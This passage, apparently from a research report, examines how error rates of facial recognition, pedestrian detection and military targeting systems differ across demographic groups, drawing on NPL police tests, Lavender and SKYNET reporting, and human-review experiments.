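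The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) also tested the algorithm that the Home Office had bought from the French company Idemia as a replacement. In NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every true match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave no errors and no gap between groups. NPL then moved the threshold outside that range to check for differences between groups. At a threshold low enough to give 5% false positives overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant. At a threshold high enough to miss 5% of true matches overall, the software found 90.2% of Black women and 98.3% of Asian men.

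*Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between differential performance, where groups' scores differ, and differential outcomes, where the decisions differ. Idemia's algorithm had some differential performance, but it had no differential outcomes with these photographs at a well-chosen threshold.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the most recent of the NPL tests. It covers software that Essex Police uses, made by the Israeli company Corsight, and the test reused the 2022 video. At a threshold of 55, the rate of correct recognition ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, a difference that was not significant. All of these tests used the same volunteers and nearly the same custody images, so one can compare three of the algorithms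 at thresholds that give similar overall rates of false matches.

| Software and threshold | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 (photographs) | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, 2,212 (photographs) | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Corsight, 40 (live video) | 2.9% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 10.2% |

The faces hardly changed between products, yet the rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people with one product, 23 times with another and 1.6 times with the third. The gap therefore depends heavily on the algorithm, and a newer product does not guarantee a smaller one. The Corsight figures come from moving faces in street video and from a setting well below the one Essex uses, so that row is less comparable than the other two.

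NPL judged whether Corsight's software was equitable at a given threshold and watchlist size, not in general. It accepted a gap between groups if the gap was not statistically significant or was too small in practice to matter to the people concerned. For the second condition, it used the national guideline that false alerts should affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. At a threshold of 50, the expected false alert rate for Black women was 0.27% with a watchlist of 18,000 and 0.03% with one of 1,800. NPL therefore judged the system inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one, although the ratio between groups was the same with both.

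NPL's finding of no significant difference in false alerts between groups at a threshold of 55 is based on seven alerts, triggered by three people. The published group rates imply that one Black woman triggered five of them. Seven alerts are too few to establish or rule out a difference between groups. At thresholds of 50 and below, which produced more alerts, the difference was significant, and Black women again had the highest rate.

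Essex Police had also commissioned a field trial by the University of Cambridge. In it, 188 actors walked past active police vans in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reported that, at the same threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist. The rate in NPL's replayed video was 89%. Men were more likely than women to be correctly recognised, and Black participants more likely than others. Computer Weekly quoted Matt Bland, a criminologist involved in the study, as saying that an offender passing the cameras is more likely to be identified if Black.

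The software missed more of the white people it was looking for, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. The trial also produced six false alerts, four of them involving Black participants, who made up 23.8% of the observations, as relayed in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If the six alerts were independent, an imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But they may not have been independent, since one person can trigger several alerts, and the researchers called the finding suggestive.

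Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) stated in May 2026 that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That is too strong, given NPL's results at thresholds of 50 and below and Cambridge's four alerts out of six. It more fairly describes NPL's result at 55, the setting the force kept. Deployments had resumed in April, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports Corsight AI's own count of no false matches in 353,000 scanned faces.

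Who is harmed by a false match also depends on the kind of search. A live camera can lead police to stop the wrong passer-by. A database search can return someone's old custody photograph as a possible suspect, so the mix of faces that police search for affects who is at risk. NPL estimated who the top false candidates would be if that mix followed British arrest figures, using the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.70. White men, who are about 69% of people arrested, would make up 29% of the top false candidates, the largest share of any group. Black women, who are about 1% of people arrested, would make up 9%.

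Field results are harder to interpret than controlled tests, but they can show similar differences in error rates. US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the regulators noted higher false-positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. A difference between stores may come from the software, the cameras, the photographs on the watchlist or how staff used the system, and only a test that varies one of these at a time can separate these causes.

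### Detecting that a person is there

There is less research on person detection than on face recognition, and its measures are less consistent. Most of it concerns self-driving cars. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) had online workers sort the pedestrians in a large collection of American dashcam images into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups. They then ran standard research detectors on the images, some trained on general photographs and some on the driving images. Performance was about five percentage points lower, on average, for pedestrians with darker skin.

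This result is a difference in average precision, which combines missed people and false alarms across many thresholds, so it does not mean that the detectors overlooked an extra five in every hundred darker-skinned pedestrians. The main version of the measure also gave no credit when a detector found a person but drew a box that did not closely overlap the correct one. The models were academic ones, not those in any car on the road. The study is good evidence that skin tone can affect detection, but weak evidence of how many people a real system would miss.

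In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandao (2019) labeled children, adults, men and women in an older set of pedestrian photographs and tested 24 leading detectors on it. All 24 missed a larger share of children than of adults. On average, they also missed a slightly larger share of women than of men, but the difference was not significant.

In the largest test of this kind, Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images, to which they added 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for sex and 3,513 for skin tone. The published version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports a miss rate 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and significant differences by sex at night. Their 2023 preprint had put the age gap at 19.67 points and also reported a miss rate 7.52 points higher for darker-skinned pedestrians than for lighter-skinned ones. The published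 summary stresses age and omits the skin-tone figure, so 7.52 points should not be treated as a settled estimate.

Across these studies, the gap between children and adults is larger and more consistent than the gap by skin tone, but it has received much less attention. Children are short and take up fewer pixels at a given distance, and adults or parked cars easily hide them. None of these factors depends on colour, so the gap between children and adults may persist even where the gap by skin tone disappears.

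Gustafson and colleagues (2023) at Meta built FACET, one of two newer benchmarks with better labels. It contains 32,000 images showing 50,000 people, and trained annotators recorded their apparent skin tone, age group, gender presentation and hair type. A standard detector did somewhat worse on people with darker skin, and the difference could be larger for those with tightly coiled hair. However, the annotators judged these traits by eye, and poor lighting can make skin look darker, which makes it hard to separate the effects of skin tone and lighting.

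Xiang and colleagues (2025), at Sony AI, avoided part of this problem by asking people about themselves. Their benchmark, FHIBE, has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who all consented and were paid. It covers person detection, face detection and face matching, among other tasks. Models tended to do better on younger people and those with lighter skin, but the ranking of groups varied by task and model. Some matching models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers traced this partly to their hairstyles varying more between photographs of the same person.

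Nearly all of this evidence comes from colour photographs taken at about eye level. Published comparisons between groups appear to be rare for thermal images, aerial images and very long-range video. A detector that finds adults and children equally well from a car might not do so from 1,000 metres above, where a child may cover only a few pixels.

### Why the rates differ

Training data is the most common explanation for these differences, and there is good evidence for it. In its 2019 tests, NIST found that many algorithms had high false match rates for East Asian faces, but several from Chinese developers had low ones. Drozdowski and colleagues found the same pattern more widely in their survey of the research. No race was harder for every algorithm, but an algorithm's country of origin made a clear difference, presumably because of the faces its developers used for training. Wilson and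 colleagues found a similar clue in pedestrian detection. Their driving images contained more than three times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned ones, and giving the rarer group more weight during training reduced the detection gap.

Rathgeb and colleagues report that several studies found a balanced training set was not enough to make face recognition fair, which suggests that unequal numbers of examples are not the whole explanation. One group may need more examples than another because its members vary more or its photographs are worse. A training set balanced by race can also leave out old women or children. The survey by Drozdowski and colleagues found that both kinds of error were fairly consistently worse for women across studies. The country where an algorithm was developed does not explain this difference.

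False matches also occur because faces resemble each other. On its current page, NIST attributes them mainly to anatomical resemblance, because they happen even in excellent photographs. Resemblance depends partly on the algorithm, not only on the faces themselves, because software compares faces using the features it has learned to measure. If it learned them mostly from white faces, it may distinguish white people well but give two different Black women a high similarity score. NIST also notes that false match gaps arise where one group's scores are shifted upwards, which can happen if the training images under-represent that group.

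NPL's results support this reading, because Cognitec's and Idemia's algorithms had different gaps on the same faces. The gaps should have been similar if anatomy set a fixed limit. Anatomy does set a limit in extreme cases. When NPL compared one pair of identical twins with each other, their scores fell in the range typical of two photographs of the same person. NPL left those comparisons out of the error rates.

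Poor exposure and contrast mainly cause false negatives, where the system fails to recognise the right person. NIST's examples are dark skin in too little light and fair skin in too much, both of which remove detail from the face. The best experimental evidence comes from a US government test by Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019). They measured how much light the skin of 363 volunteers reflected, then tested the volunteers on 11 commercial camera systems. The systems were slower and less accurate for people whose skin reflected less light. The size of this effect varied greatly with the camera, so a better camera can narrow the gap without any change to the matching software.

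Height also affects recognition, because a camera at a fixed height sees very tall and very short people at an angle, which NIST lists as a source of false non-matches. Crowds make this problem worse. On the busiest day of the 2022 tests, the NEC system recognised people shorter than 170 centimetres on 77% of their walks and taller people on 91%. Across all five days, it recognised 84% of those under 21, but most of them were cadets who had attended on that busiest day. Mansfield therefore attributed their lower rate to a combination of age, height and crowding. Reporting the results by age alone would have suggested that the software struggled with young faces.

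Such coincidences can also favour a group. More Black volunteers attended on the day when Corsight's software did best, which NPL notes contributed to the differences in recognition between ethnic groups. The software's recognition rate ranged from 84% on its worst day to 93% on its best, a slightly wider range than that between demographic groups. When researchers cannot test every group with the same light, crowd and camera, differences in those conditions can account for part of the gap they measure.

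Image quality also affects false matches, although NIST found that they occur even in perfect photographs. In Cardiff, heat disabled the police cameras, and officers installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. It captured smaller faces at worse angles, and recognition fell until NPL relaxed the settings that decide which faces are good enough to process. Relaxing them in London also raised the rate of correct recognition, but Mansfield observed that some of the extra face images were poor and more likely to match the wrong person. An operator who relaxes these settings to miss fewer people can therefore increase false matches without changing the match threshold.

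The main reason for caution about the Idemia result is image quality. The photographs in that test had about 200 pixels between the eyes, and most showed people facing the camera. The Home Office, which planned a trial of the new algorithm in early 2026, says police search with images from CCTV, doorbells, dashcams and phones. On worse images, the scores for true and false matches may overlap again, leaving no threshold free of errors. The group differences that NPL found outside the error-free range could then affect real searches.

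## Which differences carry over to military target profiles

Writers who expect unequal error in weapons usually infer it from civilian results. In *The risks of autonomous weapons*, Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that nobody has documented bias in autonomous weapons, because no force has used them on a large scale. They nevertheless call it "intellectually dishonest" to claim that the bias seen throughout civilian life would be absent from war. An older ICRC blog post, *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, makes the same inference from failures of face recognition. The inference depends on military systems using the same kinds of model as civilian ones, learning from similar data, using similar sensors and performing a similar task.

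### How far the inference holds

The premise that military and civilian systems use the same kind of model has the best support because, as Bode noted, armed forces increasingly work with civilian technology companies. But we can't infer much from the kind of model about the size of the gap in error rates between populations, which varied enormously between face recognition products in NPL's tests.

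Military and civilian systems are only partly similar in their training data. Developers often take a model trained on a large public image collection and retrain it for their own purpose, so some civilian faults may carry over to military products. According to Chandler, more than half the images in ImageNet, one of the largest public collections, came from the United States and Britain, and less than 3% came from China and India. Accuracy fell from 97% on ImageNet to between 50% and 55% on photographs of objects tipped on their sides, shot at odd angles or surrounded by clutter.

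Retraining on war footage changes which people are rare in the data, because front-line footage shows many soldiers and few children. The ICRC post uses a Google demonstration to show how software can misclassify rare examples. The software had learned mostly from drawings of plain shoes and trainers, and it classified high heels as "not shoes". Anyone can see that mistake, but people might not notice which minority a targeting system had misclassified.

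Much of the evidence on skin tone comes from cameras that record visible light reflected from the skin. A thermal camera records the heat that bodies give off, so skin colour should make little difference to it. The gap between children and adults stems partly from size, so it is more likely than the skin-tone gap to carry over to thermal images, though this is a prediction from physics and not a test result.

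The premise about the task is the weakest. None of the civilian tests of face recognition or person detection measures whether software can distinguish a fighter from a civilian. For profiles built on behaviour, the COMPAS reoffending score is a closer civilian comparison. Chandler cites follow-up research that found COMPAS's proxy variables had substantially different meanings depending on a person's race or gender.

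Many target profiles also contain no face or skin data, which is the most serious objection to the inference. A missile that homes in on the radar signature of an air defence vehicle cannot be worse at recognising darker-skinned women, because it does not detect people, and phone records do not show skin colour. Error rates from face recognition tests therefore cannot be applied to weapons that use such profiles. These weapons' errors may still be unequal across groups, because any feature can be good evidence about one group and poor evidence about another.

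Suppose, for example, that 60% of fighters in every population use prepaid phones. In a town where 5% of civilians also use them, the phones are twelve times as common among fighters as among civilians, so having one is some evidence of fighter status. In a camp of migrant workers where 50% of civilians use them, they are only 1.2 times as common among fighters, so having one is almost worthless as evidence. A profile that flagged every user of a prepaid phone would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 civilians in the town and 500 of every 1,000 in the camp, even if the sensor and the software worked perfectly.

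Civilian research gives reason to expect that errors will differ between groups, but only an analysis of each target profile can show which groups are affected and by how much.

### A named person found by face

Civilian results carry over most directly when a force searches for a named person by face, because the task is the same and the product may be too. Three anonymous Israeli intelligence officials confirmed to The New York Times that Israel uses face recognition in Gaza, Ynetnews reported. According to the newspaper's March 2024 account, the software came partly from Corsight, which also supplies Essex Police, and sometimes wrongly identified civilians as wanted militants. An army spokesman declined to comment on activity in Gaza. The account concerned people soldiers stopped and detained, not people they chose to strike, and gave no error rates for any group.

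A test that compares only local groups with one another can miss a harmful difference between populations. Testing in London can show that one ethnic group suffers more false matches than another, but nearly everyone in an occupied town may belong to the group with the higher rate. Suppose a developer chooses a threshold that gives three false matches per 100,000 comparisons in a mixed population, and the rate in the town is ten times higher. If the comparisons are independent, a civilian's chance of a false match against a list of 1,000 wanted people rises from about 3% to about 26%.

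Women may not face a higher risk of being wrongly targeted, even though NIST found a higher false match rate for them. Software seldom confuses a woman with a man, so if a list of wanted people is almost entirely male, most of the civilians the software wrongly matches to it will be men. The make-up of the list can therefore reverse a gap that a laboratory measured correctly.

Some disabilities add a difference in error rates that the main face recognition tests have not measured. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues point out that face or iris recognition may fail for people with eye deviation, certain skin conditions or difficulty holding their head straight. Such a failure is a false non-match, which would protect a wanted person from recognition but could endanger a civilian who has to prove their identity at a checkpoint.

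Low precision also carries over. The ICRC post cites police figures, obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, showing that 95% of the matches made by NEC's software in Britain were wrong. Precision can be that low simply because hardly anyone in the crowd is on the watchlist, though the post presents it as a failure of recognition. A force searching for a few hundred fighters among a million residents would face the same problem.

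### A fighter known by uniform or weapon

Faces and skin matter much less when the software looks for a uniform or a rifle. Chandler describes an exercise in which cadets trained miniature robotic tanks to attack balloons, with red ones representing enemy fighters and other colours representing civilians. A uniform works somewhat like the red balloon, and where both armies wear one, the profile may separate soldiers from civilians fairly well. But uniforms and weapons vary between regions, and Chandler notes that algorithms have a limited ability to adjust from one setting to another. Software trained on one army's camouflage might therefore flag hunters or farm workers in similar clothing.

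The effect of poor visibility does carry over from civilian vision research. Low light, distance and clutter make it harder to distinguish a spade from a rifle, just as they make it harder to detect a pedestrian. A community that works in the fields before dawn would therefore be misclassified more often than one that works indoors, although the two look alike to a camera in good light.

The larger new gap concerns civilians who do carry weapons. Besides hunters, SIPRI mentions people who carry them at ceremonies or religious festivals and men who celebrate with gunfire. Better object recognition would not help these civilians and could raise their false-target rate by detecting rifles that a weaker system would miss. To reduce these errors, the profile itself has to change, for instance by requiring evidence of hostile conduct as well as a weapon, but such evidence raises the problems of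 inferring status from behaviour.

### A fighter inferred from behaviour or phone data

A profile based on calls, contacts and movements needs no camera, so the known gaps in face recognition and person detection do not apply, but the problem of proxies remains. The Israeli system Lavender has attracted the most attention. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers choose the threshold above which someone can become a target. The magazine +972 first described the system in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to a summary by Longreads (2024), the magazine found that the army had marked tens of thousands of people.

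The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. In its reply to The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

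The best technical evidence is a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. The presentation weakens any claim that Israel had no such predictive tool, but it does not show how officers used one in the war that began that October.

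The tool used positive unlabelled learning. Developers give the algorithm a set of people they already suspect and a much larger set whose status they do not know. It finds characteristics that the suspects share and scores everyone else on how closely they match. This can work if the known suspects are typical of all fighters. If most of them come from one heavily watched neighbourhood, the algorithm will also learn whatever else is common there, and that neighbourhood's civilians will score higher than civilians elsewhere.

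The reported indicators could produce more errors for some groups than for others. The Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, lists communication patterns, names and nicknames, and the use of devices previously associated with militants. A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander, which Human Rights Watch cites, suggests others, such as belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Families repeatedly displaced by bomb damage change addresses often, and people who cannot afford a new phone buy used ones. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) relays reports of mistakes involving shared names and inherited phone numbers. Errors could plausibly cluster in these ways, but no one has published how many civilians in each group the system marked.

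The best-known figure for Lavender's accuracy does not show whether its errors fall unequally across groups. Ynetnews reports that an intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that the system was 90% accurate. If this means that 90% of the people it marked were fighters, it is a measure of precision. Suppose the system marks 10,000 people, including 1,000 civilians, in a population with two million civilians. The false-target rate is then 0.05%. If all 1,000 are adult men, and adult men are a quarter of those civilians, their rate is 0.2% and everyone else's is zero. Many other distributions of errors across groups would also give 90% precision.

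Men may well bear most of these errors. According to Chandler, gender and age were deciding factors in whether someone was an acceptable target in the war in Afghanistan. An algorithm trained on records of that war would probably treat men of military age as potential targets and women and children as non-combatants, turning a judgement made in particular circumstances into a general rule. Removing sex and age from the data might not prevent this, because clothing, weapons or phone habits can still indicate both.

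Officers reportedly also used sex as a final check on Lavender's output. Longreads quotes +972's finding that they typically spent about 20 seconds on each target to make sure the person was male. This check would catch women whom the system had marked by mistake, but not civilian men.

SKYNET, an American programme, provides some figures but little information about differences between groups. In 2015, The Intercept published National Security Agency slides leaked by Edward Snowden. They described searching Pakistani phone records for people who travelled and communicated like al-Qaeda couriers. Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, received a high score, but he denied belonging to al-Qaeda. Reporters who interview militants visit the same places and call some of the same people, so as a group they may have a high false-target rate, though one journalist's score is not enough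 to establish it.

Ars Technica's 2016 analysis of the slides pointed out that the agency had only seven known couriers and 100,000 randomly selected phone users to test the program on. One version missed half the couriers and had a false alarm rate of 0.18%. At that rate, a search of 55 million phone users would flag about 99,000 innocent people. The slides do not show that anyone was killed because of a score. Seven couriers are also far too few to compare the program's performance across groups.

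### An object with people near it

When the target is an object, a person's main risk is that the software or the planner overlooks them. Differences in how reliably pedestrian detectors find different groups therefore carry over to any system that counts bystanders from images, and the difference between adults and children is the most worrying. Skin tone does not matter if a system counts phones instead, but SIPRI warns that software using phone activity as a sign of civilian presence may miss people with little access to phones or the internet.

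Israel has used phone data in this way. Human Rights Watch describes a tool that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked more than a million phones to estimate how many residents had left each one. Officers told journalists that the military used this information to help determine what it could do in an area and which weapons it would use. Before the war, Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions for a little over two million people, or roughly one for every two. If an analyst doubled the number of phones to estimate the population, a family of eight with one working phone would count as two people. After Israel cut the power lines, a family that could not charge its phone might not be counted at all. Families with many children or no generator would be most at risk of an undercount.

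Human Rights Watch also found data on an Israeli military website that appeared to come from such a system, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Old figures are less accurate for people who have moved since the census than for those who stayed. According to SIPRI, people with disabilities make up about 16% of a population in peacetime but up to 30% during conflict. A tool that used peacetime figures would underestimate their number even if it had been accurate when the war began.

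Classifying objects can also produce unequal errors. A weapons store is military by nature, but a house used as a temporary command post is military only because of how people use it. SIPRI's workshop participants considered objects that are military only through use more vulnerable to bias, because classifying them depends on interpreting people's movements, and the software might misclassify an unfamiliar religious practice as enemy activity. The NZ Herald reports that Israel's Gospel software lets soldiers search years of satellite images for small changes on farmland that suggest a new tunnel or a buried rocket launcher. Farmers who dig wells or irrigation channels would produce more such changes than people in a town, and no public test shows how well the software distinguishes farm digging from military digging.

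The strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 used a target profile of an object. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times that operators programmed a small Russian drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, the drone selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, according to Ukrainian experts and military officials. It crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

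The account depends largely on Ukrainian investigators. They found no antennas on the drones, which carried cameras and an Nvidia minicomputer, and said they could tell from unencrypted code what the drone had been trained to recognise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news site's summary of the report, notes that officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the article does not show the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed the minicomputer's model from photographs and said it does not sell the product in Russia, although resellers offer it widely. Meduza's summary includes no response from the Russian authorities.

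The strike provides no evidence of a group gap. The three people died near an object that the drone was apparently seeking, and nobody has suggested that the software classified them as targets because of their age or appearance. If the software had no category for people, it would have missed every civilian at the station, so its missed-civilian rate would have been 100% for every group. Local officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. If so, the drone could recognise its target perfectly and still attack a civilian object, and an error rate would not measure that main problem.

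### A person surrendering or wounded

Fighters who surrender, or whose wounds have put them out of action, are protected from attack. A system that fails to recognise them makes the same kind of error as one that classes a civilian as a target. Lower detection rates for people who are small or partly hidden may carry over, because software cannot classify the posture of someone it has not detected. Facial differences matter little unless the system uses facial expressions. New differences in error rates come from the signs the software uses to identify someone who has stopped fighting.

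Discussing SIPRI's hypothetical loitering munition that recognises raised arms, several participants objected that gestures of surrender depend on culture and context. Suppose the munition recognises 95% of people who raise both arms but only 10% of those who surrender in another way. If 90% of the fighters in one group raise both arms to surrender, it will fail to recognise 13.5% of that group's surrenders. If only half the fighters in another group raise both arms, it will fail to recognise 47.5% of theirs. A laboratory that tested only raised arms would report a 5% failure rate for both groups.

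Injury can create the same gap within a single culture. Someone with a shattered shoulder cannot raise both arms, and a wounded fighter lying beside a rifle may resemble one lying in wait. Examples of real surrenders are also rare. SIPRI notes that datasets often contain too few people who are out of the fight, so developers may have to rely on actors or simulations. Those substitutes will contain only the gestures the developers thought to include.

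Díaz Figueroa and colleagues point out that wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames change a person's height, speed and ability to react. The UN's special rapporteur on disability rights has questioned whether AI weapons could judge if an assistive device makes someone a threat. One system may therefore fail to detect a civilian in a wheelchair, while another may detect them but mistake the chair for military equipment. Reducing the first error without checking the second could cause more wheelchair users to be classified as targets.

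Unexpected responses cause similar problems. A deaf person cannot obey a shouted warning, a blind person cannot see a warning light, and someone with an intellectual impairment may not understand an order. People with psychosocial disabilities may shout, move suddenly or not respond at all, and software could classify any of these responses as hostile. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues doubt that adding disabled people to the training data would solve the problem, because disability does not fit into a few fixed categories. More examples should still help with common cases such as wheelchairs, but much less with behaviour that varies from person to person.

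### When nobody knows who was a fighter

Testers in a face recognition trial can establish whether a match is right because the volunteers know who they are. Whether someone is a fighter is seldom known with that certainty. In wars between a state and an armed group, according to SIPRI, that status depends mainly on what people do and what function they perform for the group. Someone may take part in fighting one week and not the next, and members of armed groups have good reason to hide their role. According to the ICRC post, it is rarely possible to get clear information after a strike about whether the casualties were legitimate targets.

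People also disagree about what the label means. Fortune (2024) reports the claim that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers. If so, the system learned to treat those workers' contacts and habits as signs of militancy. Human Rights Watch raises a similar concern about Israel's broad definitions of terrorist groups, which in the West Bank have covered Palestinian human rights organisations. Software that reproduced such labels perfectly would score 100% when tested against them, because the test would not count mislabelled civilians as errors.

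Recording civilians as fighters can greatly change the measured gap between groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 civilians and 100 fighters, and the software flags 90 of the fighters in each. It wrongly flags 20 civilians in group A and 40 in group B, so the false-target rates are 2% and 4%. The force records everyone in group A correctly, but it records 20 of group B's 40 wrongly flagged civilians as fighters.

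| | Group A | Group B, actual | Group B, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Civilians flagged | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| False-target rate | 2% | 4% | 2.04% |
| Fighters | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Fighters flagged | 90 | 90 | 110 |
| Precision | 82% | 69% | 85% |

The 20 mislabelled people are missing from both the error count and the civilian count, so the recorded rate is 20 out of 980, or about 2%, which hides a twofold gap. Recorded precision is even more misleading, because each mislabelled civilian counts as a success. A flag in group B is less reliable than one in group A, but the records make it look slightly more reliable.

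The gap disappears because the labelling mistakes fall on people the software had flagged. If the force had mislabelled 20 of group B's civilians at random, on average fewer than one of them would have been among the 40, and the recorded rate would have stayed at about 4%. In practice, the software and the people who label its results are likely to make mistakes about the same people. An analyst who checks a flag may consult the same phone records that produced it, and an officer may record a dead man as a fighter because he was on the target list. The sample behind Lavender's reported 90% would have this weakness if the people who checked it used the same intelligence as the system.

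A larger sample would not solve the problem. With a million civilians in each group and the same share of mislabelled people, the recorded rates would still be about 2% for both groups, with less statistical uncertainty. Wrong labels can also create a gap where none exists. If group B's true rate were also 2%, but the force recorded ten of its 90 flagged fighters as civilians, the recorded rate would rise to 30 out of 1,010, or about 3%. The force's records alone would not show whether wrong labels had hidden a gap or created one.

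## Whether human review reduces or widens the difference

The United States and some other countries have policies that require human oversight of the use of force, so a person will often see a software flag before anyone acts on it. To judge the software fairly, a military needs to know how unequal soldiers' errors are without it, and how reviewers change the software's errors. There is some evidence on both, but nearly all of it comes from laboratories and civilian work.

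### People as the baseline

The most direct comparison comes from face recognition. Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, put the same kinds of question to 545 US residents without special training, six models the researchers had trained themselves and three commercial systems. One task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The other was to find a person among nine faces of the same gender and skin type, with these results:

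| Correct answers, one face among nine | People | Academic models | Commercial systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 55.5% | 89.9% | 96.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 73.1% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 67.2% | 91.3% | 96.7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 78.3% | 94.7% | 98.7% |

Dooley and colleagues concluded that people and the academic models were biased to a similar degree. That is true of the ratio, since both made about twice as many errors with darker-skinned women as with lighter-skinned men. But the gap was 22.8 percentage points for people and 4.8 for the models, so using the models instead of these people would have prevented many errors with darker-skinned women while hardly changing the ratio. Two of the commercial systems made too few errors to show any difference between groups.

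People also did somewhat better with faces that matched their own skin type. Psychologists have long known of this "other-race effect", so a human baseline depends on who the reviewers are. Soldiers serving abroad may do worse with local faces than local police would.

Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification*, gave 54 Black and 51 white participants a harder test, using 20 pairs of faces that an older algorithm and some of the human volunteers had found especially difficult. Two leading commercial systems made no errors, while the people's median scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test is weak evidence about human bias, because the researchers chose pairs that were equally hard for both races. But it does show that machines differ, since one open-source model scored 1.00 on the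 white faces and 0.72 on the Black ones.

### The decision to shoot

Judging whether someone is armed is closer to targeting than recognising a face is. Correll and co-authors introduced a laboratory version of this decision in 2002. In the task, described in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, participants look at neighbourhood scenes until a person appears holding a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, then press "shoot" or "don't shoot". When they have 630 milliseconds to respond, they are more likely to shoot unarmed Black targets than unarmed white ones. When they have 850 milliseconds, the bias tends to appear in their speed instead, and they shoot armed targets faster if the target is Black and take longer to press "don't shoot" if an unarmed target is Black.

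Mekawi and Bresin combined 42 such studies in *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* (2015). Mekawi told NPR (2015) that people were quicker to shoot armed Black targets than armed white ones and more "trigger-happy" with Black targets in general. Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black* reported little agreement on the cause.

Later experiments have not always reproduced the racial gap in decisions to shoot unarmed targets, the error that matters most for civilians. *Pulling away from the trigger*, which had a large enough sample to detect modest effects, found no such gap. Participants were instead more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed white men. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* compared Arab and white targets, and its bias also came from responses to armed targets. Police and civilian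 participants made fewer errors and responded faster when the armed person was Arab. In targeting terms, both studies found a gap in the share of fighters detected, while the 2002 study found a gap in the false-target rate.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that a person's appearance can affect a hurried decision to shoot. But they do not provide a false-target rate for soldiers, who have training, orders and other information, and do far more than press a key in response to a still photograph.

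### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

A reviewer protects civilians only by rejecting wrong flags, which automation bias can prevent. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

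Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, they then received advice that might be right or wrong, and they could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

In the easier trials, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages are of all trials, including ones where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a thoroughly tested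 adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both.

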